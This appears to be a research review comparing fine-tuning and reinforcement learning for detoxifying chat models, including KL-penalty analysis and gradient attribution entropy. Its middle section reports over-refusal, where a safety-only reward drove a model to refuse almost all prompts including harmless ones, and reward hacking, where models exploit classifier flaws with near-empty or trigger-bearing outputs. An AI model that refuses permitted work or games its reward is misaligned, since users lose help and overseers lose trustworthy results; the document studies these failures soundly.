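With β at 1, both sets of rewards cut toxic replies from 22% to about 1%, so a toxicity score could not distinguish the two models. But the share of replies that argue falls from 50% to 39% when the scorer rates bland replies higher, and rises to 64% when it rates bland and arguing replies equally. With equal ratings, bland and arguing replies gain the probability that toxic replies lose, and the ratio of bland to arguing replies stays at 0.56. At the optimum, the model shifts toward bland replies when the scorer favors them.

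The KL penalty keeps the model from becoming entirely bland. A model that always gave the bland reply would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.27, for a net value of 0.73. The optimal model gets a reward of only 1.57, but its penalty is 0.33, for a net value of 1.24. Weakening the penalty lets the model become blander, while strengthening it preserves some of the toxicity.

Real classifiers can easily produce such a gap. In the examples from Scalena and colleagues, a stock warning about stereotypes scored 0.13 for toxicity, and an objection that quoted the insult scored 0.38. If the reward is 1 minus toxicity, the warning's reward is 0.25 higher. This difference multiplies the ratio of such warnings to such objections by only 1.3 when β is 1, but by 148 when β is 0.05.

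The scale of the reward matters as much as β. A reward based only on whether toxicity is below 0.5 would score the warning and the objection the same. In the guide copied by BOINC AI, the developers instead used the classifier's raw output for "neutral", before conversion to a probability, because training ran more smoothly. Raw outputs have no upper limit, so the model can keep increasing its reward by sounding more harmless. On the closely related log-odds scale, a reply with a 99% probability of being neutral scores 2.4 higher than one with a 90% probability. With β at 1, that gap favors the safer-sounding reply by a factor of 11. If the reward were the probability itself, the gap would be 0.09 and the factor only 1.09.

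### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the end point of perfect optimization, and real training stops earlier. On the way there, replies with equal rewards can drift apart. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized learner that maximizes the average reward. The log of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

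p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage over the average reward. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains faster, simply because the learner samples it more often.

In the example where bland and arguing replies both earn +1.5, this equation favors arguing replies because they start out more common. Without a KL penalty, the ratio of arguing to bland replies would grow from 1.8 to about 4.5 by the time toxic replies had fallen to 1%. If the starting shares were swapped, bland replies would gain just as much. A chat model that already tends to refuse could therefore refuse more after training, even if the scorer rates both kinds of reply equally. The KL penalty counteracts this drift, but Sinha and colleagues argue that it needs careful tuning to do so.

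Grouping replies into three kinds also hides how much the wording varies within each kind. A stock refusal has nearly the same wording every time, so it can be the most common single reply even if arguments are more common as a group. If the drift acts on individual wordings, it would favor the refusal.

The model also learns only from replies it samples, so a counter-argument it never produces receives no reward. Likewise, in the formula, a reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Fine-tuning on counter-narratives first might help by making counter-arguments common enough for the scorer to reward them.

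### Quark and PPO on GPT-2

In an early experiment, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) compared supervised training and reinforcement learning on GPT-2, which had no instruction tuning. The reinforcement learning used Perspective API as the reward. The results for the supervised method, DAPT, came from earlier work in which researchers had trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text. That text was ordinary writing rather than replies to hate.

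Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty, and separately with their own method, Quark. Quark samples continuations, sorts them by reward into five groups, and attaches a special token to each group. The model then trains on all five groups with the standard next-token loss and a KL penalty, so it learns what high-scoring and low-scoring text looks like. To generate text, the researchers give the model the token for the highest-reward group.

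The table shows results for 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger version of GPT-2 predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent text. Diversity is the number of distinct two-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Chance of at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
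|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |

Both reinforcement learning methods reduced toxicity far more than DAPT did, but they also slightly reduced diversity. They had an advantage because Perspective provided both their training reward and the toxicity scores used to evaluate them. Low perplexity may also partly reflect closeness to the original GPT-2, since perplexity was measured with a related model.

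As a separate check, human raters compared a continuation from Quark with one from another model for 100 prompts. Each cell gives the share of comparisons that favored Quark, then the share that favored the other model.

| Quark against | Less toxic | More topical | More fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21%, 7% | 22%, 14% | 26%, 19% |
| DAPT | 12%, 12% | 20%, 16% | 23%, 18% |
| PPO | 12%, 12% | 22%, 14% | 28%, 18% |

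Quark tied with DAPT and PPO in raters' toxicity judgments on these prompts, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found it less toxic than every alternative. It beat both on a second set of prompts, from a collection of creative writing. The tie with DAPT seems surprising given the large gap in Perspective scores. One likely reason is that the automatic measures are based on the worst of 25 continuations, while raters saw randomly chosen ones, most of which were probably harmless whichever model wrote them. Part of the gap could also come from training Quark on the same classifier used in the test.

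Raters judged topicality by whether a continuation was natural, relevant and consistent with the prompt. Quark did slightly better on this, so there is no sign that it lowered toxicity by changing the subject. But a continuation can stay on topic by agreeing with the prompt, and none of the test prompts was toxic, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to hateful ones. Raters also never compared PPO with DAPT directly.

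A variant of Quark that trains only on the best-scoring group of texts comes closer to restriction. When Lu and colleagues tested it on their validation prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.194 to 0.115, but diversity fell from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. This version was the least toxic and by far the most repetitive. The researchers suspect it overfitted to the best-scoring texts.

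Removing Quark's KL penalty made little difference. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.192 and perplexity was 13.3 without the penalty, compared with 0.194 and 12.7 with it. Training on all five groups may already have kept the model close to its original style, so the result may not apply to PPO.

### Toxicity across the stages of RLHF

Rewarding a model for general human preference does not necessarily reduce toxicity. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured toxicity before RLHF, after supervised fine-tuning, and after a final stage of either PPO or direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. The study used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Llama, none of them previously instruction-tuned.

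The training data was Anthropic's public collection of about 100,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. Supervised fine-tuning used only the chosen replies. In 69% of held-out pairs, the reward model for PPO picked the reply that people had preferred.

Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning, then fell after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible and probably within the margin of error. The pattern was similar for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and even when the model was told to be rude.

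The training data may explain this result. Perspective scored 5.7% of the chosen replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones as toxic, so imitating the chosen replies meant imitating some toxic text. The comparison between chosen and rejected replies discouraged toxicity, but probably only weakly, because their average scores were close (0.13 and 0.18). Quark's reward, by contrast, measured only toxicity.

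In another test, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju asked the models whether they agreed with stereotypes about demographic groups. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the models learned from the preference data to go along with users. Toxicity scores tend to miss this kind of agreement, so they can stay flat while a model gets worse.

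The models' output also became more predictable at each stage. Llama's average perplexity on its own continuations fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 5.72 after PPO or 5.94 after DPO. Toxicity barely changed, so making output more predictable is not enough to make a model less toxic.

### Over-optimized rewards and caution

Reward over-optimization, or reward hacking, occurs when a model keeps raising its score by exploiting errors in the reward function while its replies get worse. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) write that early RLHF training typically improves both the score and the replies, but continued training can make replies redundant or overly cautious. The usual defense is a KL penalty, which they say reduces the problem but also restricts useful changes.

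A classifier can be accurate on its own test data and still make a poor reward. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to complete Sudoku grids, using a classifier's prediction of whether each grid was valid as the reward. They had deliberately mislabelled 0.05% of the classifier's training examples, marking invalid grids that ended in 7 as valid. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on similar data. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid.

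Their experiment with news summaries is closer to restriction. The reward was a classifier's estimate of whether a summary was faithful to every article in a set. The classifier had not been trained on summaries shorter than seven tokens, so it hadn't learned how to judge them. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the model's summaries had two tokens or fewer. A nearly empty summary contains almost nothing that could be unfaithful, much as a refusal contains almost nothing that could be toxic. The same incentive applies to models of any size, although these were small and specialized.

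The clearest recent case is the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained the chat model Qwen3-4B with GSPO, a newer algorithm, using only harmful prompts. One reward gave 1 to replies that their safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, judged safe and 0 to all others. A hybrid reward added a helpfulness model. It capped unsafe replies at −10 and refusals at −5, and gave other replies their helpfulness score. The table shows results without the model's optional reasoning mode. Two other models judged safety, and one of them, WildGuard, also detected refusals.

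| Training | Refusals | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| Safety reward only | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Hybrid reward | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% |

The safety reward made the model refuse almost everything. Refusal is often a reasonable response to the 2,000 harmful prompts in the test, but the test also contained 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused more than 130 of the harmless ones. Scores on mathematics and coding tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

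The formula does not fully explain this result. The safety reward gave the same score to a safe refusal and a safe answer, so at the exact optimum their ratio would stay the same for each prompt, and the share of safe answers could not fall. Based on WildGuard's classifications, at least 52% of the original model's replies were safe answers, compared with at most 3.4% after training.

Part of the explanation may be that replies Qwen3Guard labelled "controversial" also earned no reward, including some that WildGuard would have passed. Sharing weights across prompts could also matter, because the model can earn the reward on every prompt by refusing, whereas a safe answer has to be different each time. The training set also contained no harmless prompts, so the model was never penalised for refusing them. Scoring refusals and safe answers equally is therefore not enough in practice to keep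 a model from becoming more restrictive.

The hybrid reward solved most of the refusal problem, though the two judges' scores differ on how much it reduced safety. A low refusal rate also doesn't prove that the model engaged with the prompts, since a reply that changed the subject would avoid the refusal penalty and only the helpfulness model might score it lower.

Other teams have also had to balance safety against helpfulness. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that handles images and text, trained with separate terms for safety, helpfulness and the refusal of harmless requests. When the weights on safety and needless refusal were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the researchers had to make the safety weight much larger. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports a better balance from rewarding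 safety on harmful prompts and task completion on harmless ones than from using a single preference score for both. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a small model trained with one reward for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning and another for giving a safe final answer. The model refused fewer ambiguous requests without becoming less safe.

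## The direct comparison of the two methods

Fine-tuning can make replies bland through stock phrases in the data, and reinforcement learning can do so through a reward that favors harmless text. To see how these effects differ in practice, researchers have to train the same model both ways. Scalena and colleagues did this in a short workshop paper presented in December 2023 at EMNLP, a language processing conference. It seems to be the only published study that directly compares counter-narrative fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They scored the replies for toxicity and estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the replies.

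### How they trained and tested the models

The starting models were the chat version of RedPajama 3B and the instruction-tuned version of Falcon 7B, which have about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, respectively. RedPajama dates from May 2023, according to Together AI's *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023).

Both methods used DIALOCONAN's invented dialogues between haters and NGO operators. In fine-tuning, the models learned to predict the dialogues with the standard loss. For reinforcement learning, the code by DanielSc4 removes the last reply from each dialogue, and the model writes its own. PPO then adjusts the model based on a hate-speech classifier's score. Judging by the setting's name, the code removes only the final reply, so the operator's earlier replies stay in the prompt. The model would then have seen expert counter-narratives during reinforcement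 learning too, but without any reward for imitating them.

The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a model for analyzing text, trained on about 40,000 examples that annotators wrote and labelled over four rounds. Perspective API supplied the final toxicity scores, so the reinforcement learning models had no advantage from training on the classifier used to evaluate them. The RoBERTa classifier detected hate speech, which usually means abuse of a group, whereas Perspective scores rudeness of any kind. The reward may therefore have done little to discourage ordinary insults.

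Scalena and colleagues trained low-rank adapters with both methods. They tested the models on prompts that RealToxicityPrompts labels as challenging, keeping the 5,549 with a Perspective score of at least 0.5. That number is hard to explain, because Gehman and colleagues describe only 1,225 prompts that drew at least one highly toxic continuation from each of their five original models. TensorFlow's listing of the dataset includes a true-or-false field called "challenging". If that field marks the same 1,225 prompts, the test must have used a broader selection.

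The code puts each test prompt in quotation marks after the user's name and then adds the bot's name. The models therefore replied to the text as a chat message, whereas GPT-2 continued the text in the original use of the dataset. This format suits a study of replies, but it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models would continue hateful text if the prompts had no speaker names.

### Toxicity before and after training

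Both methods reduced toxicity in all four comparisons. The relative changes in the table follow from the rounded values that Scalena and colleagues report.

| Model | Test texts | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Change, fine-tuning | Change, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | P | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −31% | −23% |
| RedPajama 3B | P+C | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.16 | −41% | −27% |
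| Falcon 7B | P | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −20% | −20% |
| Falcon 7B | P+C | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | −21% | −7% |

The original heading is "Toxic Completions %", but the values look like proportions. If they were percentages, 0.13 would mean seven toxic replies to 5,549 prompts, and fine-tuning would have reduced that number from seven to five. DanielSc4's download page for the reinforcement learning adapter lists 0.217, 0.129 and 0.160 for RedPajama, without a percent sign. These round to the values in the P+C row, so 0.13 almost certainly means 13%.

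DanielSc4 calls the same figures "Toxicity Level", which could mean average toxicity scores rather than shares of toxic replies. The relative changes would stay the same, but an average of 0.13 would not show how many replies crossed the threshold. The labelling on these pages is not very careful. *RedPajama INCITE Chat 3B v1 FT LoRA 8bit test1* repeats the three figures for the fine-tuned adapter but describes that adapter, too, as a product of reinforcement learning, probably because DanielSc4 copied the text.

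The label P+C, short for "Prompts (+Completions)", is also unclear. It probably refers to whole sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, which contains both the prompt and the original continuation of each web sentence, with a separate toxicity score for the continuation. The two examples that Scalena and colleagues print support this reading, because both are complete sentences. It would also explain why the P+C values are higher, since a complete insult gives a model's reply more to agree with than half of one. The label is unlikely to mean that the researchers scored each prompt together with the model's reply, because all the prompts were already toxic and the shares would probably be much higher than 11% to 22%.

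Alternatively, P+C may cover only prompts whose original continuations were also toxic. That set would be smaller, because toxicity in this dataset is usually confined to one half of the sentence.

A rough estimate of sampling error helps show which differences matter. If each value in the table is a share based on one reply to each of the 5,549 prompts, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/5549). The 95% margin of error is then about 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points for the values and 1.0 to 1.5 points for the difference between two models. If the values are average scores, the margins are no larger, because scores between 0 and 1 vary at most as much as yes-or-no outcomes with the same average.

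For RedPajama, both reductions are well outside this margin. The methods differ by only one point in the P row, which could be chance, but by 3.1 points in the P+C row, which probably isn't. Falcon's results are less clear. The two methods tie in the P row, and the one-point reduction from reinforcement learning in the P+C row could be sampling error.

Scalena and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, with fine-tuning slightly ahead. That description fits the P rows, but in the P+C rows fine-tuning removed about one and a half times as much toxicity as reinforcement learning from RedPajama, and apparently about three times as much from Falcon. The Falcon ratio is very uncertain because the original values are rounded to two decimal places.

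This margin doesn't account for variation between training runs. The study reports one result for each method and model, and training again with another random seed could change the ranking.

The classifier could also have biased the comparison, since Perspective sometimes scores good counterspeech as toxic. If the fine-tuned models had learned to write such replies, their measured toxicity could be too high, and their advantage over reinforcement learning could be larger than measured. Someone would have to read the flagged replies to check this.

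### Gradient attribution and attribution entropy

In *On the explainability of Large Language Models detoxification*, slides for a master's thesis on the same experiment, Scalena asks whether training affects how much the model relies on the prompt. To find out, the researchers used feature attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each input token contributed to a prediction. Some of these methods remove or disturb a token and measure how the prediction changes, while others use gradients (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

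The calculation with gradients has four steps:

1. The model represents each prompt token i as a list of numbers, x_i, called its embedding.
2. For a given reply token, let f be the model's score for producing it. The gradient ∂f/∂x_i contains the rate at which f changes as each number in x_i changes.
3. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, reduces the gradient to a single score, g_i = ‖∂f/∂x_i‖.
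4. Dividing by the total gives each token a share, p_i = g_i / Σ_j g_j, and the shares add up to 1.

A large share means that the model's score for the reply token is sensitive to small changes in that prompt token. The L2 norm can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether the prompt token made the reply token more or less likely.

Attribution entropy measures how evenly the shares spread over the prompt:

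H = −Σ_i p_i log2 p_i

For example, take the prompt "Migrants only come here for the benefits." and count each word and the full stop as one token, eight in all. If every token has a share of 1/8, the entropy is

8 × (1/8) × log2 8 = 3 bits

which is the maximum for eight tokens. If "Migrants" has a share of 0.65 and the other seven tokens have 0.05 each, it is

0.65 × 0.62 + 7 × 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 1.92 bits

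Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens. This is 8 in the even case and about 3.8 in the uneven one.

The maximum entropy for n tokens is log2 n, so longer prompts can have higher entropy. A 24-token sentence can have one bit more than a 12-token half-sentence. This could affect comparisons between groups of prompts with different lengths, but not comparisons between models that receive the same prompts.

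### What the attribution analysis found

Scalena and colleagues computed this entropy at each step of the reply, for both models before and after training. They also split the prompts by whether the original model's reply was clearly toxic, with a score of at least 0.66.

They found that fine-tuning seemed to spread importance more evenly over the prompt, whereas reinforcement learning left the distribution about the same. In the original models and those trained with reinforcement learning, entropy rose steeply after the first few reply tokens. The researchers interpret this as a sign that specific parts of the prompt strongly influenced the reply. They present the results as curves and do not quantify the difference.

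The rise shows that the start of a reply was sensitive to only a few prompt tokens. The entropy doesn't show which tokens these were. They could be insults, but they could also be part of the chat format, such as the bot's name at the end of the prompt. The name signals that a reply should begin, so the first reply token may depend heavily on it.

Scalena and colleagues call the result a difference in "prompt reliance". It would be easy to go further and conclude that the fine-tuned models engaged with the prompts while the others merely said less. That conclusion requires four premises:

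1. Gradients show how much each prompt token influenced the reply.
2. More even influence means greater reliance on the prompt as a whole.
3. Training changed how the model uses the prompt, and the result doesn't simply reflect the new wording of its replies.
4. A reply that relies more on the prompt engages with what it says.

### Gradients as evidence of influence

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to an embedding. Measuring how much a word influenced a reply requires knowing what happens without the word, which is a large change. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) therefore treats gradients as an approximation of influence. It also notes that attention weights, which take less compute to obtain than gradients, are often unreliable explanations of model behavior.

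Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested several attribution methods on text classifiers whose most important tokens they already knew. They added artificial tokens to some of the training texts and made those tokens determine the label. The trained models then classified new texts with these tokens almost perfectly, while models without this training did no better than chance. The artificial tokens must therefore have been the most important ones, so a good attribution method should rank them at the top.

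The L2 norm of the gradient worked very well for BERT, a transformer like the chat models. Between 87% and 100% of the tokens it ranked highest were correct, and the figure was at least 99% on a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. When the gradient was multiplied by the embedding, another common method, only 29% to 59% were correct. In one film review, the L2 norm ranked "eastwood" as the most important token, while two other methods ranked it as the least important.

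This supports Scalena and colleagues' choice of the L2 norm, but the tasks were somewhat different, since BERT was choosing between two labels and the chat models were writing text. Bastings and colleagues also found that the norm worked much worse for an older type of network, so good results for one model don't guarantee good results for another.

Their test also checked only whether the right tokens ranked highest. An attribution method could pass it and still give a misleading entropy, because entropy depends on the scores of all the tokens. Suppose the true shares are 0.65 for one token and 0.05 for each of seven others, and noise in the gradients adds 0.1 to each score. The first token still ranks highest, but after rescaling its share is 0.42 and the others are 0.083 each, and the entropy rises from 1.92 to 2.62 bits.

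Confident predictions may also make the scores misleading. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the saturation problem, in which the gradients of a network that fits its data well approach zero. The researchers argue that the ambiguity of language limits this problem in large language models. Stock phrases, however, are not very ambiguous. If f is the probability p of the reply token, the gradient includes a factor of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 hides how small they were, even for a token that the model would produce after almost any prompt.

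*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) defends these methods for typical practical uses, since many users only want to know which part of the context the model refers to most. This defense doesn't cover the entropy result, which depends on the exact size of the scores and not just on which tokens rank highest.

### Spread and total reliance

Even if the gradients are accurate, entropy measures how evenly influence is spread over the prompt, not how much influence the prompt has. Each reply token also depends on the reply's earlier tokens. Suppose the prompt has eight tokens. In model A, each has 1% of the total gradient score, which gives the prompt 8%. In model B, one token has 52% and the other seven have 4% each, which gives the prompt 80%. After rescaling the prompt scores to add up to 1, A has an entropy of 3 bits and B has 1.92. Model A has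 the more even attribution, but it relies on the prompt only a tenth as much.

Scalena and colleagues don't specify whether they rescaled over the prompt alone or over the prompt and the earlier reply tokens together. If they included the reply, the entropy over the prompt tokens would be

sH + s log2(1/s)

where s is the prompt's share of the total and H is the entropy of the prompt scores on their own. With eight even scores and a prompt share of one half, this gives 2 bits instead of 3. Higher entropy after fine-tuning could then partly reflect greater total reliance on the prompt, which would help the argument for engagement. But the prompt's share usually shrinks as a reply gets longer, which would tend to lower this version of the entropy. The steep rise that the researchers observed therefore fits rescaling over the prompt alone somewhat better.

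The later paper *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) measures total reliance more directly, comparing the total attention and gradient share of the prompt with that of the model's written reasoning before an action. The prompt received the larger share of both, partly because the prompts were longer, which the comparison deliberately didn't correct for. The paper also tests how models act when given reasoning that conflicts with the action the prompt had led to. Versions from later in training kept to the original action more often. This suggests that reliance on the prompt grew during training, and the evidence doesn't depend on gradients.

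*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score for a token's influence on the whole reply:

A_i = log [Pr(reply | prompt) / Pr(reply | prompt without token i)]

Suppose a model answers the statement about migrants with a remark about work visas and benefits. If masking the word "benefits" made this reply 50 times less likely, the word's score would be log 50, or 3.9. For a stock reply such as "This statement is offensive", masking almost any single word might change very little, so every token might score about 0.01. Rescaling those scores would give even shares and the maximum entropy of 3 bits. A model that almost ignores the prompt could therefore appear to use all of it. Reporting the scores before rescaling would avoid this mistake.

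### The wording of the replies

The entropy figures come from each model's own replies, so they reflect both how a model processes the prompt and what it writes. Fine-tuning on counter-narratives greatly changes what a model writes. An abusive continuation may repeat a name or an insult from the prompt, which makes it sensitive to a few words. A sentence about harmful stereotypes repeats less of the prompt, and its attribution might be more even in any model.

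One could test this by giving each model the same prompt and the same reply, then computing the gradients for the reply's tokens. If the fine-tuned model still had the more even attribution, training must have changed how it uses the prompt. If the difference disappeared, the wording of the replies would be the better explanation. Scalena and colleagues don't report such a test.

There is some evidence that style alone can account for large changes in behavior. An, Kim and Kim, in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained models on replies without the instructions they answered. The models could still respond to a wide range of instructions, much like models trained on both. Since the training data contained no instructions, the models must have learned to match replies to instructions earlier, and training on replies was enough to bring that ability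 out. Fine-tuning on counter-narratives could work in the same way, by teaching the model what kind of reply to give and relying on its existing ability to connect replies to prompts.

Fine-tuning on almost anything might also change a model's toxicity or attribution. *The Effect of Fine-Tuning on Language Model Toxicity* reports that a small amount of low-rank adapter training on non-adversarial data can significantly change how toxic a model's output is. The comparison by Scalena and colleagues lacks a model fine-tuned on ordinary dialogues, so it can't separate the effect of counter-narratives from that of further fine-tuning in general.

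Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, ask for this kind of control, which they call a placebo. They argue that comparing explanations from before and after training doesn't explain why behavior changed. They also want researchers to use the same inputs for both versions of the model, check that the result holds when prompts are rephrased, and test the proposed cause by intervening on it. Scalena and colleagues used the same inputs for all versions but report none of the other checks.

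### From reliance to engagement

Engagement here also requires a reply to be non-toxic, so a reply can depend strongly on the prompt without engaging with it. Relying more on a hateful prompt can make a reply more hateful. In one printed example, the prompt insults a woman called Joanna, and the original RedPajama model's reply repeats her name and the insult and adds the hope that a bus will hit her.

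It's also unclear whether a specific counter-argument should have high or low entropy. The remark about work visas responds mainly to the words "migrants" and "benefits", so its attribution might be quite uneven. The table illustrates plausible patterns for different replies and contains no measurements.

| Reply | Total reliance on the prompt | Spread over its tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Argument against one specific claim | High | Uneven |
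| Answer to the statement as a whole | High | Even |
| Refusal set off by a slur | Moderate | Uneven |
| The same stock reply to everything | Low | Even |

High entropy could thus come from a thoughtful answer or a stock reply, and low entropy from a precise argument or a refusal.

The best evidence that even attribution accompanies better counter-narratives comes from Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues, who found that evenly spread attention was linked to specific replies. But they measured attention, not gradients, and compared replies only from models trained to write counter-narratives. Their result doesn't show that a difference in entropy between a counter-narrative model and an ordinary chat model can be interpreted the same way.

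Research on instruction tuning suggests that a good reply can also depend on using the prompt selectively. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA, which has no instruction tuning, with Vicuna, a chat model based on it. They used the gradient times the embedding to estimate how much the probability of each reply token would fall if a given prompt token were missing. They then rescaled the scores for each reply token and discarded the lower ones.

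From these scores they calculated an "importance density" for each prompt token, which is high when the token strongly influences many parts of the reply. The density is the sum of the token's remaining scores over the reply, divided by the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. A prompt token with the same high score for 16 reply tokens has a density of 8, compared with 1 if it influences a single reply token. The researchers also corrected the densities so that different replies could be compared.

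The table shows the average density of the instruction words on three test sets. Annotators judged whether each Vicuna reply in the first comparison had followed the instruction. A reply counted as following it if it gave relevant information, even if that information was incorrect.

| Test set | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all replies | LLaMA, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
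| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Instruction words influenced more of Vicuna's reply when it followed the instruction than when it didn't, and they influenced Vicuna's replies more than LLaMA's. Individual replies varied a lot on this measure, with standard deviations of about 0.5, so a single reply's score is weak evidence of whether it followed the instruction. In one example, the instruction words mattered throughout Vicuna's reply, while some of the other text in the prompt mattered less than it did for LLaMA. Vicuna, which did the task better, therefore seems to have concentrated on the relevant part of the prompt.

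This doesn't contradict Scalena and colleagues' finding, since importance density measures how a prompt token's influence spreads over the reply, while attribution entropy measures how influence spreads over the prompt. But for studying engagement, importance density has the advantages of concerning specific words and having been checked by Wu and colleagues against human judgments of whether the replies were relevant. In a hateful prompt, the corresponding words would be those that make the claim. A similar study could test whether these words influence more of the reply when the model disputes the claim than when it gives a stock response.

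*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) also found that training made models more responsive to particular parts of the prompt. The researchers compared attention to sentences with and without an instruction in front. In LLaMA, the instruction made less difference in the deeper layers, which are closer to the output. In Vicuna and Alpaca, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, it made more difference there. Noise in front of the sentence didn't have this effect, so the models were responding to the instruction, not just to extra text.

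### The unchanged entropy after reinforcement learning

Scalena and colleagues write that reinforcement learning didn't noticeably affect the original attribution distribution. However, their graph shows entropy, and two different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, if "Migrants" had a 0.65 share of the attribution before training and "benefits" had that share afterwards, with 0.05 for each of the other tokens, the entropy would be 1.92 bits both times. The evidence shows that the spread of attribution stayed about the same, but the model might have come to rely on different words.

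An unchanged spread also doesn't show restriction. The original models had the same spread, and they often replied to hate with abuse. A model that had learned to refuse everything might well show a change, because its replies would depend less on the prompt, but refusals triggered by particular insults could leave the spread much as it was. The result is compatible with restriction, engagement or a mixture of the two.

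A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning changed the models less. It tends to reach solutions close to the starting model, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found, and a KL penalty strengthens this tendency. In the P+C rows, reinforcement learning also reduced toxicity less than fine-tuning did. Comparing the two methods after an equal change in the models' output probabilities would show whether any difference in attribution remains. Scalena and colleagues don't report the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty, or how much either method changed the models.

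Reinforcement learning may also have taught the model to respond differently to the same parts of the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning rely more on features they could already extract easily after pre-training. Insulting words are probably easy for a model to recognize. Training could then teach the model to answer them with a friendly reply instead of an abusive one, and the same words would remain important.

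The printed replies don't support a simple contrast between engagement and refusal either. Scalena's diagram illustrates reinforcement learning with "Sorry, this is offensive and I cannot …" and fine-tuning with "The statement is false, there are …", but these seem to be illustrations rather than real output. Neither of the two reinforcement learning samples that Scalena and colleagues print is a refusal. In the Joanna example, the reply calls her intelligent, talented and a complex character with her own motivations, then adds that her behavior has often been hurtful. It invents facts about a stranger and partly agrees with the insult, but it responds to what the prompt said about her. It scored 0.43 for toxicity.

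Falcon's friendly passage about brotherhood mostly changes the subject, although it mentions that an ugly nose doesn't matter much. The fine-tuned version responds to the content of the racist statement, which it describes as treating physical appearance as the most important thing a person can have. But most of its reply consists of general warnings, and one sentence says twice that the statement reinforces stereotypes. The researchers chose these samples as successful examples, so the samples can't show how common either kind of reply was.

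The project's to-do list contains a small hint of restriction. In it, DanielSc4 plans to fix an error that occurs when replies have fewer than four tokens, so some models must have written very short replies during development. DanielSc4 doesn't say which models these were or link the short replies to reinforcement learning, and the software may have avoided the problem in the final runs by requiring longer replies.

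### Other differences between the trained models

The experiment compares two combinations of data and training method, so even a reliable difference in attribution could have several causes. The most important is that fine-tuning gave the models complete expert replies, while reinforcement learning gave them only a score for what they had written themselves. A 40-token counter-narrative provides 40 words or word pieces to imitate, including arguments the model might never have produced on its own, while a score contains no arguments. Any advantage of fine-tuning might come from this extra information rather than from supervised learning itself.

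An experiment could separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the counter-narratives by having the original model write several replies to each prompt, then fine-tuning it on the reply that the hate-speech classifier scores best. Both methods would then learn from the same classifier, without any expert text. If fine-tuning still made attribution more even, the counter-narratives couldn't be the reason.

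The thesis slides label the reinforcement learning results "RL-hf", but the reward came entirely from a classifier. The results therefore don't show how RLHF would affect attribution or engagement.

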